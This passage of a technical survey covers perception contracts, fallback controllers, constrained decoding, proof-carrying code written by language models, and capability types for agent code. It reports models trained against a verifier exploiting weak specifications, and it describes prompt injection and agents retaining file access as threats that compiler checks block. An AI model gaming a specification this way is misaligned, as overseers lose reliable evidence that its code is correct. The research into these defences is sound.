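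A fixed order of operations or integer arithmetic is probably practical for a small controller on a single processor, and error margins look practical for medium-sized image classifiers that use 32-bit numbers. None of the four remedies is ready for a large language model that runs in 16-bit arithmetic on many GPUs.

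## Contracts between learned components and the code around them

No verifier can prove that a network always estimates the distance to an obstacle correctly, and the same is true of the car's camera-based position estimate in a crosswind. The braking program that uses the network must still rely on some property of its estimates. Contracts can state what each part of a system requires of the others, even when engineers can test one of the parts but not prove it correct.

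### How contracts compose

An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G), in which A plays the part of the precondition and G that of the postcondition. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) also defines a valid environment for the component, as one that satisfies A. For example, a car could have these two contracts:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Camera network | visibility of at least 100 m | perceived distance at most 10% above the true distance |
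| Braking program | perceived distance at most 10% above the true distance | the car stops before the obstacle |

Together, the two parts should need only good visibility, because the network supplies what the braking program assumes. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) gives the general rule. The composed guarantee is G₁ and G₂, and the composed assumption is

(A₁ and A₂) or not (G₁ and G₂).

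Each guarantee counts as met whenever its own assumption fails, so the network can't break its contract in fog. When visibility is good, A₁ holds. If both guarantees also hold, the perceived distance is accurate enough for A₂ to hold too. If either guarantee fails, the second half of the formula is true. Good visibility therefore implies the composed assumption.

A component can replace another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. A new network that errs by at most 5% can replace the old one without a new proof about the braking program. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) points out that this suits learned components, which change often. After retraining, engineers only have to recheck the network's own contract.

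Given a contract for the whole car and one for the braking program, the quotient returns the least demanding contract that the missing part could have.

### Blame

When a program checks contracts as it runs, a failed check also shows which part is at fault. The caller is at fault if a precondition fails, and the component is at fault if a postcondition fails.

Functions passed as arguments complicate this. Suppose the braking program receives a function `distance` that must return a non-negative number for any picture. Nobody can test every picture when the program receives the function. Findler and Felleisen solved this in 2002 by wrapping the function and checking each later call. If `distance` returns −3, the error appears inside the braking program, but the blame goes to whoever supplied `distance`. If the braking program passes it something that isn't a picture, the blame goes to the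 braking program.

The car can detect that a distance of −3 is wrong from the returned value alone, but to check "at most 10% above the true distance", it would need to know the true distance. Engineers can usually assign blame for such an error only afterwards, for instance with recordings from a better sensor. Composing the parts' contracts narrows the search for the fault, since a crash in good visibility then means that at least one part broke its contract. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) bases its diagnosis on composed contracts.

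Run-time contracts work better on the code that builds and trains a network. Ahmed and co-authors (2023) wrote such contracts for Keras, a deep learning library. A programmer might combine a loss function that expects probabilities with a final layer that returns raw scores. The shapes match and training runs, but the network learns badly. A contract on the library call can reject the combination and identify the calling code as the source of the error. The Keras contracts found 259 bugs in 272 buggy programs. Since every program in the test had a bug, this figure doesn't show how often the contracts would reject a correct program.

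### The braking car

A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 20²/(2 · 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the perceived distance can exceed the true distance by 10%, an obstacle 40 metres away can appear to be 44 metres away, so the car must start braking when the perceived distance is 44 metres.

This assumes that the car measures the distance continuously. At 10 frames a second, it travels 2 metres between frames. At a true distance of 41.9 metres, it could perceive 46.1 metres, not brake, and be at 39.9 metres when the next frame arrives. To be safe, it has to brake once the perceived distance is 1.1 · 42 = 46.2 metres or less.

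Now suppose the network breaks its contract in 0.1% of frames, independently of other frames, which is once every 100 seconds on average. Most of these failures do no harm, because no obstacle is near the critical distance. Raising the threshold by another 2.2 metres would cover any single bad frame, and two bad frames in a row would occur only about once in 28 hours.

But errors in neighbouring frames are rarely independent. If glare blinds the camera for ten frames in a row once every 1,000 seconds, the failure rate is still 0.1%. The car travels 20 metres during those ten frames. If it starts braking 20 metres from the obstacle instead of 40, it hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 · 5 · 20), or about 14 m/s.

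Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, avoid assuming that frames are independent by bounding the errors over a whole drive. They build on conformal prediction, which sorts measured errors and uses a high-ranking one as the bound. For example, if we take the worst error from each of 99 recorded drives, the 90th smallest will bound the worst error of a new drive with probability at least 90%. The new drive must come from the same source as the recorded ones, but the frames within it can depend on each other in any way. Geng and colleagues set separate bounds for different situations, because camera images may blur at high speed, and then calculate which states the vehicle can reach.

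### Deriving the permitted error from the safety proof

The 10% in the example was arbitrary. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) derives the permitted error from a proof that the controller is safe with perfect perception. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. In the braking example, the invariant is that the car can still stop in time.

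An estimate is acceptable if the invariant still holds after the controller acts on it. At a true distance of 42 metres or more, the braking car can accept any estimate because it can safely wait for another frame. Between 40 and 42 metres, the estimate must be at most 46.2 metres so that the car brakes. An estimate that is too low only causes needless braking. The permitted error depends on the situation, so a fixed limit of 10% is stricter than necessary.

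A perception contract is a formula that specifies which estimates are acceptable for a given true value. Astorga and colleagues prove that the system is safe if the network satisfies the contract in every state the system reaches and the model of the vehicle covers everything the real vehicle can do.

The method's test case is a simulated electric vehicle in a lane 4 metres wide. A network estimates the vehicle's heading and its distance from the centre line, and a conventional controller steers. The contracts are too complicated to write by hand, so a program learns each one as a decision tree from pairs of true and estimated values. A solver then looks for an unacceptable estimate that the tree allows. If it finds one, the program adds it to the data as a forbidden example and learns a new tree.

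The training data were 24,144 pairs, divided into 40 regions by position and heading. The first invariant required that the vehicle's combined error in position and heading never grow. This was too strict near the centre line, where a tiny misjudgement about which side the vehicle is on can make the controller steer away from the line. Under this invariant, all training estimates were acceptable in only 22 regions. When Astorga and colleagues allowed small deviations near the centre, the number rose to 30. In the other ten regions, some of the network's estimates really were dangerous.

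For speeds between 2.5 and 3 m/s, the program found contracts for all 40 regions. In the ten unsafe regions, the contracts cover only the acceptable training estimates. Astorga and colleagues used 800 simulated drives to test whether the contracts could tell acceptable estimates from unacceptable ones. With the relaxed invariant, the contracts classified 99.89% of the pairs correctly in safe regions and 88.57% in unsafe ones. Some contracts lack a complete proof because the program accepted a contract when the solver returned only false counterexamples.

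Checking a contract takes about 0.003 seconds but requires the true position, so engineers can do it in a simulator or on a test track with extra sensors. The check can reveal errors that do no immediate harm. In one case, the network detected two lanes on a three-lane road and placed the vehicle in the wrong one. The contract rejects that estimate at any speed, while the invariant still held at low speed and would have failed at a higher one.

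### How often networks keep their contracts

Researchers later also studied the conditions under which a network keeps its contract. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) start with a range of weather and lighting conditions and fit a contract to sampled images. If the vehicle could leave its safe corridor under that contract, their algorithm removes the conditions in which perception is worst and repeats the process. They applied it to simulations of an aircraft landing and a drone race.

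| | Aircraft landing | Drone race |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions varied | ambient light, position of the sun | fog, ambient light |
| Estimates that met the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Test runs in the remaining conditions | 30 of 30 safe | 20 of 20 safe |
| Test runs in the removed conditions | 8 of 10 unsafe | 19 of 20 unsafe |

The algorithm found a failure that engineers might have missed. At nearly normal brightness, the sun at certain angles made the runway too bright for the network to find the markings. In dimmer light, the sun at the same angles helped the network find them.

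The safety theorem requires every estimate to meet the contract, so it doesn't apply to a network whose estimates meet it 92.4% of the time. The test runs suggest that the aircraft can tolerate the remaining errors, but 30 safe landings are too few to rule out a failure rate of several percent. The 92.4% figure also applies only to pictures from the same source as the samples, and Li and colleagues say that changes in that source are a main limitation.

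*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) presents a further version, which guarantees that the aircraft converges to its planned path, again provided the network meets the contract. The proof uses CROWN's linear bounds, and the test pictures include Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with added snow.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use contracts while the car is driving. They invert the contract so that it gives all the true states that could have produced an estimate, and the controller acts on the riskiest one. If the network reports a distance of 44 metres and may be 10% too high, the controller acts as if the distance were 40 metres.

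The 54 simulated scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With real vision networks, 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. That share is high because five of the six kinds of weather were deliberately extreme. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe and increased driving time by only 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the learned contract's set. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

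### Describing test environments in Scenic

All these percentages depend on which situations the engineers sampled. Scenic is a probabilistic programming language for describing such situations. A short program might be:

```
param weather = Uniform('ClearNoon', 'HardRainNoon')
ego = new Car
lead = new Car ahead of ego by Range(20, 60)
```

Each run produces a scene with random weather and a second car 20 to 60 metres ahead, and a simulator then plays out the scene. The program makes the assumed distribution explicit, so other people can read and criticise it.

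Vin and colleagues' ScenicProver adds contracts to Scenic. The evidence for a contract can be a set of simulations, a Lean proof or an explicit assumption, such as a sensor manufacturer's specification. ScenicProver combines the evidence without assuming that failures are independent. If perception meets its contract in at least 95% of runs and the brakes meet theirs in at least 99%, both contracts hold in at least 94% of runs, because the two failure rates add up to at most 6%.

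In one case study, an emergency braking system takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. If two of the readings are within a given error of the truth, so is the median, whatever the third is. The radar and the laser have guarantees under certain conditions, which hold in 35% of the simulated scenes. Vin and colleagues proved the perception contract for those scenes and spent all the testing time on the rest. After eight hours, they showed that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases, compared with 91.55% from testing the whole system without the proof. For a drone flying along a wall, the figures were 99.81% and 99.61%.

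The method makes better use of the same testing time, but a bound of 94.59% is far too low for a real brake. Vin and colleagues also simulated the camera by adding random noise to the true distance instead of using a neural network, whose errors are much less regular. They leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

### Fallback controllers

Engineers can also accept that the learned component will sometimes fail and have verified code take over. The usual design is the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller, a simpler controller that guarantees safety, and a decision module. The decision module switches to the simpler controller when the high-performance controller's actions may become unsafe, and switches back once the system is safe and stable. If the decision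 module and the simpler controller don't rely on the learned component, the guarantee holds whatever that component's weights are.

A verified fallback can't prevent a collision if the decision module switches to it too late. Suppose the monitor first notices an obstacle at 35 metres while the car is travelling at 20 m/s. The fallback brakes fully, as it should, at 5 m/s², but the car still hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 · 5 · 35), or about 7 m/s. The decision module therefore has to switch while the fallback can still succeed. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) makes this an explicit assumption of its proof. The system must start in a state from which a safe action exists, and that action must lead to another such state.

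The distance at which the monitor can detect an obstacle then limits the car's speed. The system that Bansal and colleagues extend uses a conventional laser-based detector, which provably detects any obstacle above a minimum height that depends on distance. The guarantee doesn't cover shorter obstacles. If detection is certain only within 30 metres, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² can travel at no more than √(2 · 5 · 30), or about 17 m/s, even if it reacts instantly.

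The older system can override the network only by stopping the car completely, which it sometimes does unnecessarily. In Bansal and colleagues' version, the safety layer first sends the learned layer a list of the limits its action would break and requests another action. It overrides the learned layer only if the second action also fails the check.

The fallback's abilities also limit how freely the learned controller can act. If engineers have certified the fallback only for a small set of states, the decision module has to switch whenever the vehicle is about to leave that set, even if the learned controller is doing well. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) calculate this set for the current context while a robot is driving, and choose among several fallback controllers to give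 the learned one more room. The robot stayed safe in their tests, even with deliberate faults.

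## Type-constrained output and proofs about model-written code

A fallback controller can protect a car from a bad steering command because ordinary code can compare the command with safe limits. Ordinary code can also check text that has to follow formal rules. A parser, compiler or proof checker can examine a language model's database query or program without inspecting the model's weights. The check can run while the model is writing or after it has finished.

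### Removing invalid tokens

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a decoding program draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. Suppose an email program asks a model to rate a message's urgency from 1 to 5 and stores the answer as an integer. The model may answer "Fairly urgent", which the program can't store. With constrained decoding, the decoding program sets the probability of every token except the digits 1 to 5 to zero and scales up the digits' probabilities so that they sum to 1. If the model gave "4" a probability of 0.03, "3" a probability of 0.01 and the other three digits zero, "4" now has a probability of 0.75. The answer is an integer from 1 to 5 whatever the model's weights are, though it may be the wrong integer.

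Longer outputs require a check that works on unfinished text. The decoder may add a token only if some continuation would make the text valid. For example, it may produce `(2 +` because `3)` would complete the expression, but not `(2 + )`, which nothing can complete. An ordinary parser can't distinguish these cases because it reports an error for both. If every token passes this check and the model may stop only when the text is complete, the finished text must be valid.

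*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) defines a programming language as the set of strings that satisfy some syntactic and semantic rules, which can include typing rules.

### From grammar to types

Grammar catches few of the errors that stop model-written code from compiling. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, found that on average only 6% of compile errors in their models' code were syntax errors. The other 94% were type errors. They worked with TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript. In one task, which is to decide whether a text contains a whole number, a model had got this far:

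```
const num = Number(text);
return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

After `parseInt(num`, CodeLlama 34B generated `, 10)`, which is grammatical but doesn't compile because `parseInt` needs a string and `num` is a number. A decoder that tracks types rejects the comma, but it should still allow `num`, because `num.toString()` is a string. To find such continuations, the decoder searches a graph in which the nodes are types and the edges are operations. From `number`, the edge `.toString` leads to a function that returns a string, and calling that function leads to `string`. The decoder therefore allows `.toString`, and with this constraint CodeLlama generated it.

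Mündler and colleagues developed the method for a small typed language and extended it to a large part of TypeScript. They tested six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on HumanEval and MBPP, two standard sets of short programming tasks. The table shows the total number of programs that failed to compile when the models wrote code from a description.

| Tasks | Programs written | Failures without constraint | With a perfect grammar check | With the type check |
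|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 3,816 | 292 | 259 | 94 |
| MBPP | 2,304 | 248 | 233 | 117 |

The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less. For Qwen2.5 32B it went from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval and from 76.3% to 76.6% on MBPP. Across the models, the average relative gain was 3.5% for code written from a description and 5.0% for code translated from Python. Small gains are expected here, since most programs already compiled. The gain was 37% when the models had to repair programs that didn't compile.

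Code with correct types can still give wrong answers. In one task, a model wrote a loop that looks for a number's largest divisor, but the function could reach its end without returning anything. The decoder required another statement, and the model sensibly added `return 1`, but `return 7` would also have type-checked.

Some compile errors remain in the table because the guarantee covers only finished programs. A model can generate an endless chain of well-typed calls that convert, slice and reverse a piece of text, and the experimenters stopped any run that reached 300 seconds. Their checker also supports only part of TypeScript, with about 11,000 lines of code compared with more than 427,000 in the official compiler. To estimate what a complete checker would achieve, they kept every program that compiled without help and applied the constraint only to the failures. The figures therefore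 somewhat overstate the current tool's performance.

A programmer can get the same guarantee by running the real compiler on the finished program and asking the model to try again if compilation fails. Constrained decoding reduces the number of attempts, but takes about 39% more time per HumanEval task and 52% more per MBPP task. It makes the most sense for small models, which fail often and are bad at repairs. Without the constraint, Gemma 2 2B, the smallest of the six models, could repair only about a third of the broken HumanEval programs.

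### How masking distorts the model's choice

Removing invalid tokens one step at a time can also change which valid answer comes out. Suppose a model has to name the database column that contains customers' names, and the only columns are `customer_id` and `client_name`. The model starts with `customer_` with probability 0.9 and with `client_` with probability 0.1. After `customer_`, it gives `name` a probability of 0.99 and `id` only 0.01. After `client_`, it always writes `name`. Because `customer_name` is not a column, `name` is removed after `customer_`, and the output is `customer_id` with probability 0.9. Without the constraint, the model would write `customer_id` with probability 0.009 and `client_name` with probability 0.1.

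The decoder allows both openings because each can lead to a real column, so the text begins with `customer_` 90% of the time. There is no column `customer_name`, so the decoder then removes `name`, leaving only `id`. It returns `customer_id` 90% of the time, although the unconstrained model would write that less than 1% of the time.

What the programmer presumably wanted was the model's answer given that the answer is valid. The model writes `customer_id` with probability 0.9 · 0.01 = 0.009 and `client_name` with probability 0.1 · 1 = 0.1, so

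P(`customer_id`, given a valid answer) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1) ≈ 0.08.

Step-by-step masking usually returns the wrong column and correct conditioning usually returns the right one, but a type checker can't distinguish the two methods because both return only existing columns.

One way to condition correctly is to have the model write whole answers until one is valid. This takes about nine attempts on average in this example (1/0.109), but it could take impractically many for a long program under strict rules.

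### Sequential Monte Carlo control

Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, treat the task as inference in a probabilistic program. The language model supplies the prior distribution over texts, and the constraint plays the part of an observation. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, built a system that does this by particle filtering. It writes several texts in parallel, each with a weight that starts at 1, and repeats three steps:

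1. Extend each text by one token, using the masked probabilities.
2. Multiply the text's weight by the total probability that the model had given to the allowed tokens.
3. Draw a new set of texts, with repeats, in proportion to the weights.

If the column example uses 1,000 texts, about 900 begin with `customer_` and 100 with `client_`. The decoder has removed nothing yet, so each text has a weight of 1. At the next token, the only continuation allowed after `customer_` had a probability of 0.01, so the total weight of those 900 texts falls to 9. The other 100 texts keep a total weight of 100. In the redrawn set, `customer_id` makes up 9/109 of the texts, which is the correct 8%.

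With only ten texts, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of them begins with `client_`. All ten then have the same weight, so the correction has no effect. Like importance sampling, the method guarantees only convergence as the number of texts grows.

The weights can also include checks that are too slow to run on every candidate token, such as executing a half-written program on a test case. The system runs such a check once per text, often only at the end of a line. Loula and colleagues tested the method with ten texts on four tasks, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for data science and 8-billion-parameter versions for the rest. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure accuracy, except on the molecule task, where they measure resemblance to drugs.

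| Task | Model alone | Grammar masking | Masking with corrected weights | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal goals for a planning problem | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.083 | 0.419 |
| Molecules | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.228 | 0.577 |
| Database queries | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.597 | 0.620 |
| Data science code | 0.213 | – | – | 0.407 |

The full method adds the slow checks and the redrawing step, which account for most of the improvement. Correcting the weights alone helped a little with molecules and queries and not at all with planning. Loula and colleagues suggest that masking may distort such formal tasks less than it distorts ordinary prose, so the column example shows a severe case rather than a typical one.

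The slow checks also use information that the model alone did not. For planning, the checker simulated a correct plan and compared the outcome with the goal the model had written. For data science, it ran the unfinished code on the test case supplied with the task and looked for crashes. Both are legitimate, but they require the user to have a correct plan or a test case. In most cases these checks added at most about 30 milliseconds per token.

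### Code that comes with a proof

Types exclude only some wrong programs. To exclude the rest, a model can write a program together with a proof that it meets a specification, and a checker then accepts or rejects the pair. Three common languages for this are Lean, Verus (which adds specifications and proofs to the language Rust) and Dafny. In Dafny, a method that finds the largest number in a list could look like this:

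```
method Max(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures m in s
  ensures forall x :: x in s ==> x <= m
{
  m := s[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |s|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |s|
    invariant m in s
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> s[j] <= m
  {
    if s[i] > m { m := s[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The line with `requires` is the precondition, and the lines with `ensures` are the postconditions. The invariants, which every pass through the loop must preserve, are the proof. The last invariant means that m is at least as large as each of the first i numbers. When the loop ends, i equals the length of the list, so m is at least as large as every number in the list, which is the second postcondition. Like a refinement type checker, Dafny turns these conditions into formulas for an SMT solver. The model has to write the invariants because solvers are good at checking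 them but poor at finding them.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code without one, because the checker rejects a bad proof and the AI can try again. He describes the checker as a small, verified program. That description fits the kernels of Lean and Rocq better than Dafny, whose users also have to trust the translation into formulas and a large solver.

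How often models succeed depends on how much of the work is already done for them. *AxDafny* (2026) notes that most public Dafny benchmarks test proofs rather than whole programs. One of them, DafnyBench, supplies everything except hints such as invariants. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) reports that the best single model solves about 89% of DafnyBench tasks and that 96% of the tasks have been solved by at least one model.

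The benchmark VeriContest gives a model a problem in plain English and requires it to write the specification, the Rust code and the proof. On its 687 problems from the practice site LeetCode, GPT-5.5 succeeded 5.51% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 1.88% of the time in single attempts. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, combined several Opus 4.7 agents into a system called VCG, which writes and repairs Dafny code, then translates it into Rust. It succeeded in 535 of 6,870 attempts, or 7.79%. They warn against comparing this rate directly with the single-attempt results, because VCG had more chances to repair its work. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, and newer models probably do better. Still, the gap between 89% and 8% suggests that filling in a proof for someone else's specification is much easier than writing the specification, code and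 proof together.

### When the specification is weak

A high acceptance rate can be weak evidence that programs are correct. Vempaty and colleagues used Opus 4.7 to repeat an earlier method by Li and co-authors, in which a model writes Dafny code that a compiler then turns into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs for HumanEval, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The method puts the expected results into `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes are true during verification and tests only when the program runs. Dafny had therefore proved properties such as termination, but not that the programs return correct results.

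Vempaty and colleagues also report that only 1.9% of the accepted programs have a postcondition that refers to a separately written specification. They acknowledge that this figure is less informative. The postconditions of `Max` above describe the maximum exactly, but they would not count because they are written inside the method.

Even a program with a postcondition can be useless. If the only postcondition for `Max` were m ≥ 0, a method that always returns 0 would pass. VeriContest looks for such gaps by turning the postcondition into a runnable test and applying it to correct and incorrect outputs. For the list [5, 3, 7], three possible postconditions give these results:

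| Postcondition | 7 (correct) | 0 (wrong) | 100 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| m ≥ 0 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| m ≥ every number in the list | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| m ≥ every number in the list, and m is in the list | accepts | rejects | rejects |

Someone has to think of testing the second postcondition with the wrong output 100 to discover that it is incomplete. Tests can reveal that a specification is weak but can't prove that it is strong enough.

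VCG always writes a separate specification and requires the proof to refer to it. Even so, 14.82% of its verified programs for the VeriContest problems and 11.48% of those for a Rust version of MBPP failed hidden tests. If the tests are right and the tools work, a verified program can fail only because its specification permits the wrong answer.

Training a model against a verifier can make the problem worse. Tan rewarded open-source models whenever Dafny accepted their programs, and the average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit gaps in the specifications. For instance, a program that returns an empty list satisfies a sorting specification that requires the result to be in order but not to contain the original numbers. Tan then removed the tasks with weak specifications and let the models revise their work in response to Dafny's error messages. The success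 rate on the remaining tasks rose from 9.7% to 31.1%, which is a more believable measure of what the models had learned.

Some newer benchmarks grade the specification along with the proof. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) presents a 400-problem benchmark that measures whether the model's specification covers the requirement and whether its code verifies against that specification. Outside benchmarks, a person usually has to judge the specification, which is easier than judging the code because the specification is often shorter. The two postconditions of `Max`, for example, fit on two lines.

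Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec*, written for the verification company Runtime Verification, that the bottleneck is now specifications and models, because proofs have become easy to produce. Their example is Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. He had Opus 5.5 formalise the code of a software kit for building agents. The formalisation was mostly in Lean and led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs. But the proofs are about a Lean model of the kit, so they apply to the kit itself only if the model matches it.

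### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

Weak specifications are less dangerous when the requirement is simple and people have already written it down. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The requirements came from fuzz tests, small programs that run a library on huge numbers of generated inputs to detect crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project maintains many of them. Anthropic and Theorem restated the requirements of 239 of these tests as theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem states that the compiled test program exits normally for any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed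 assertion. A fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of those inputs. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them. The work took a few weeks.

The proofs are too long for anyone to read. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines in total, including some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. The proof applies to the changed version of a library if Claude had to change it first.

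Because the theorems are about machine code, a compiler bug can't invalidate them. But they cover only code for RISC-V processors, in a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of Linux. Compiling the same library for an Intel server produces different machine code, which the theorems don't cover. They also don't cover parts of a library that the 239 test programs never call. And since the requirement is only that nothing crashes, an image decoder that produced the wrong image would still meet it.

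OpenNET also reports two smaller results that go further. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the compression method zlib conforms to the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust and used Verus to prove that the interpreter follows a formal account of how Python behaves. Nobody can prove that account correct, but comparing the new interpreter with the standard one is a good way to test it. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the differences were known edge cases.

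### Where the proofs stopped in lean-zip

Another verified version of zlib, lean-zip, shows why a correct proof may not be enough. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved, among other things, that compressing and then decompressing any data under 1 GB returns the original data. This theorem would also hold if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged, so lean-zip's further proofs about the compression format are important.

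*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog kirancodes.me, describes an attack on this code. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't realise the software was verified, then let it run fuzz tests over a weekend. About 106 million runs found no memory errors in the verified code, but they revealed two bugs outside it.

One bug was in the unverified code that reads the headers of ZIP archives. The header of a 156-byte file could give the size of its contents as several exabytes, and the program crashed trying to reserve that much memory. The other bug was in Lean's own runtime, C++ code that belongs to the trusted base of every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, but it computes this sum with 64-bit integers, which wrap around to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the sum is 23, so the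 program reserves 23 bytes and may then write far more than that. This bug affected every version of Lean up to April 2026.

### Learned policies that are short programs

The programs so far replace handwritten software, but a learned controller can also be a short program, which is much easier to verify than a network. In the crosswind example, a controller with output c keeps the car on the road if |c + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever the two sensor readings x and y lie between −3.25 and 3.25. Suppose training produces the one-line program c = −1.9x + 0.95y instead of a network. Then c + 2x − y equals 0.1x − 0.05y, whose absolute value is at most 0.325 + 0.1625 = 0.4875. This is below 1.25, so the car stays on the road. The guarantee still depends on the learned numbers, but anyone can check it again by hand after retraining.

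A common way to find such programs is to train a network first and then look for a short program that imitates it. In 2018, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama did this with decision trees. They proved that one tree never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong, and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. Both tasks involve a few numbers with clear meanings. Nobody has a short program that recognises a pedestrian in a photograph, so in a camera-based system the program can at best work from a network's interpretation of the picture.

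### The checked program and the next one

A proof about a program remains valid if someone retrains, replaces or deletes the model that wrote it, which is an advantage over a robustness proof. The model also doesn't have to be trustworthy, provided that the specification covers everything that matters. A specification of a program's result usually doesn't cover which files the program reads or sends elsewhere while it runs. Capability types for agent code address this.

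The proof doesn't apply to anything else the model writes. Even a small change to a verified program requires a new check. VCG's successes on VeriContest don't justify assuming that its next attempt will be correct, since more than nine in ten attempts failed. A constrained decoder ensures that every answer passing through it follows the rules it enforces, but it guarantees nothing beyond those rules. In the email example, the next urgency rating will be an integer from 1 to 5, but it could still be wrong, such as a 1 for a message about a fire.

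## Capability types for agent code

Most AI agents call one tool at a time, such as "read file", and get the result before choosing the next call. Some agents instead write a short program that calls several tools and passes data between them. A compiler can check such a program, including where the data would go, before any of it runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, a system that checks agents' programs this way using Scala 3's type checker.

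An agent can do harm by mistake or by following instructions hidden in a document or web page, an attack known as prompt injection. A common defence is a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a process can reach. But an agent that summarises a confidential file may need both to read the file and to contact the company that runs its language model. The sandbox has to permit both, so it can't stop the agent from sending the file's contents to the company.

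### Permissions as values

In most languages, any line of a program can open any file by name. In an object-capability language, code can open a file only if it holds a value, called a capability, that grants access to it, and code can't make such a value itself. Dennis and Van Horn introduced capabilities in 1966. Older capability languages enforce them only while a program runs. Scala 3's experimental capture checking also records the capabilities each value may use in that value's type.

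For example, if `f` is a file, the function `(s: String) => f.write(s)` has the type

`String ->{f} Unit`.

A function of type `String ->{f} Unit` takes text, returns no useful value (`Unit`) and may use the capability `f`. The braces contain the capture set. A function of type `String -> Unit` has an empty capture set and is called pure, so it can't write to a file, contact the network or print. The arrow in `String => Unit` allows any capability. If a function calls a helper that uses `f`, then `f` also appears in the function's own capture set, so an agent can't hide a file write inside a helper.

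TACIT grants capabilities for a limited time. The call `requestFileSystem("/data") { ... }` gives the code between the braces access to one directory. An agent might try to keep that access by returning a function that reads a file later. The function's capture set would contain the file-system capability, but the type of the block's result can't include a capability that exists only inside the block, so the compiler rejects the program. The types don't record which directory the capability covers, so the library checks each path at run time and rejects any outside `/data`.

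### Summarising confidential contracts

Suppose a lawyer asks an agent to summarise the changes between two versions of a contract, but doesn't want the cloud company that runs the agent's model to see the text. TACIT returns the contracts as values of type `Classified[String]`, a wrapper that the agent's code can't open. The code can call the wrapper's `map` method, which accepts only a pure function, applies it to the hidden text and wraps the result again.

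A simplified version of Odersky and colleagues' scenario looks like this:

```
requestFileSystem("/contracts") {
  val v1 = readClassified("/contracts/2025.txt")
  val v2 = readClassified("/contracts/2026.txt")
  val changes = v1.aggregate(v2).map((a, b) => diff(a, b))
  val summary = chat("Summarise these changes:", changes)
  writeClassified("/contracts/summary.txt", summary)
}
```

The method `aggregate` combines the two wrapped texts into a wrapped pair. The compiler accepts the line that computes `changes`, because `diff` only compares two texts and uses no capability. Now suppose the agent adds this line:

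```
v1.map(a => { println(a); a })
```

Whatever a program prints goes back to the cloud model, so `println` needs a capability, here called `io`. The function passed to `map` has the type `String ->{io} String`, but `map` requires `String -> String`. The compiler rejects the whole program and returns the error to the model, which can try again. Nothing has run, so there are no half-finished changes to undo.

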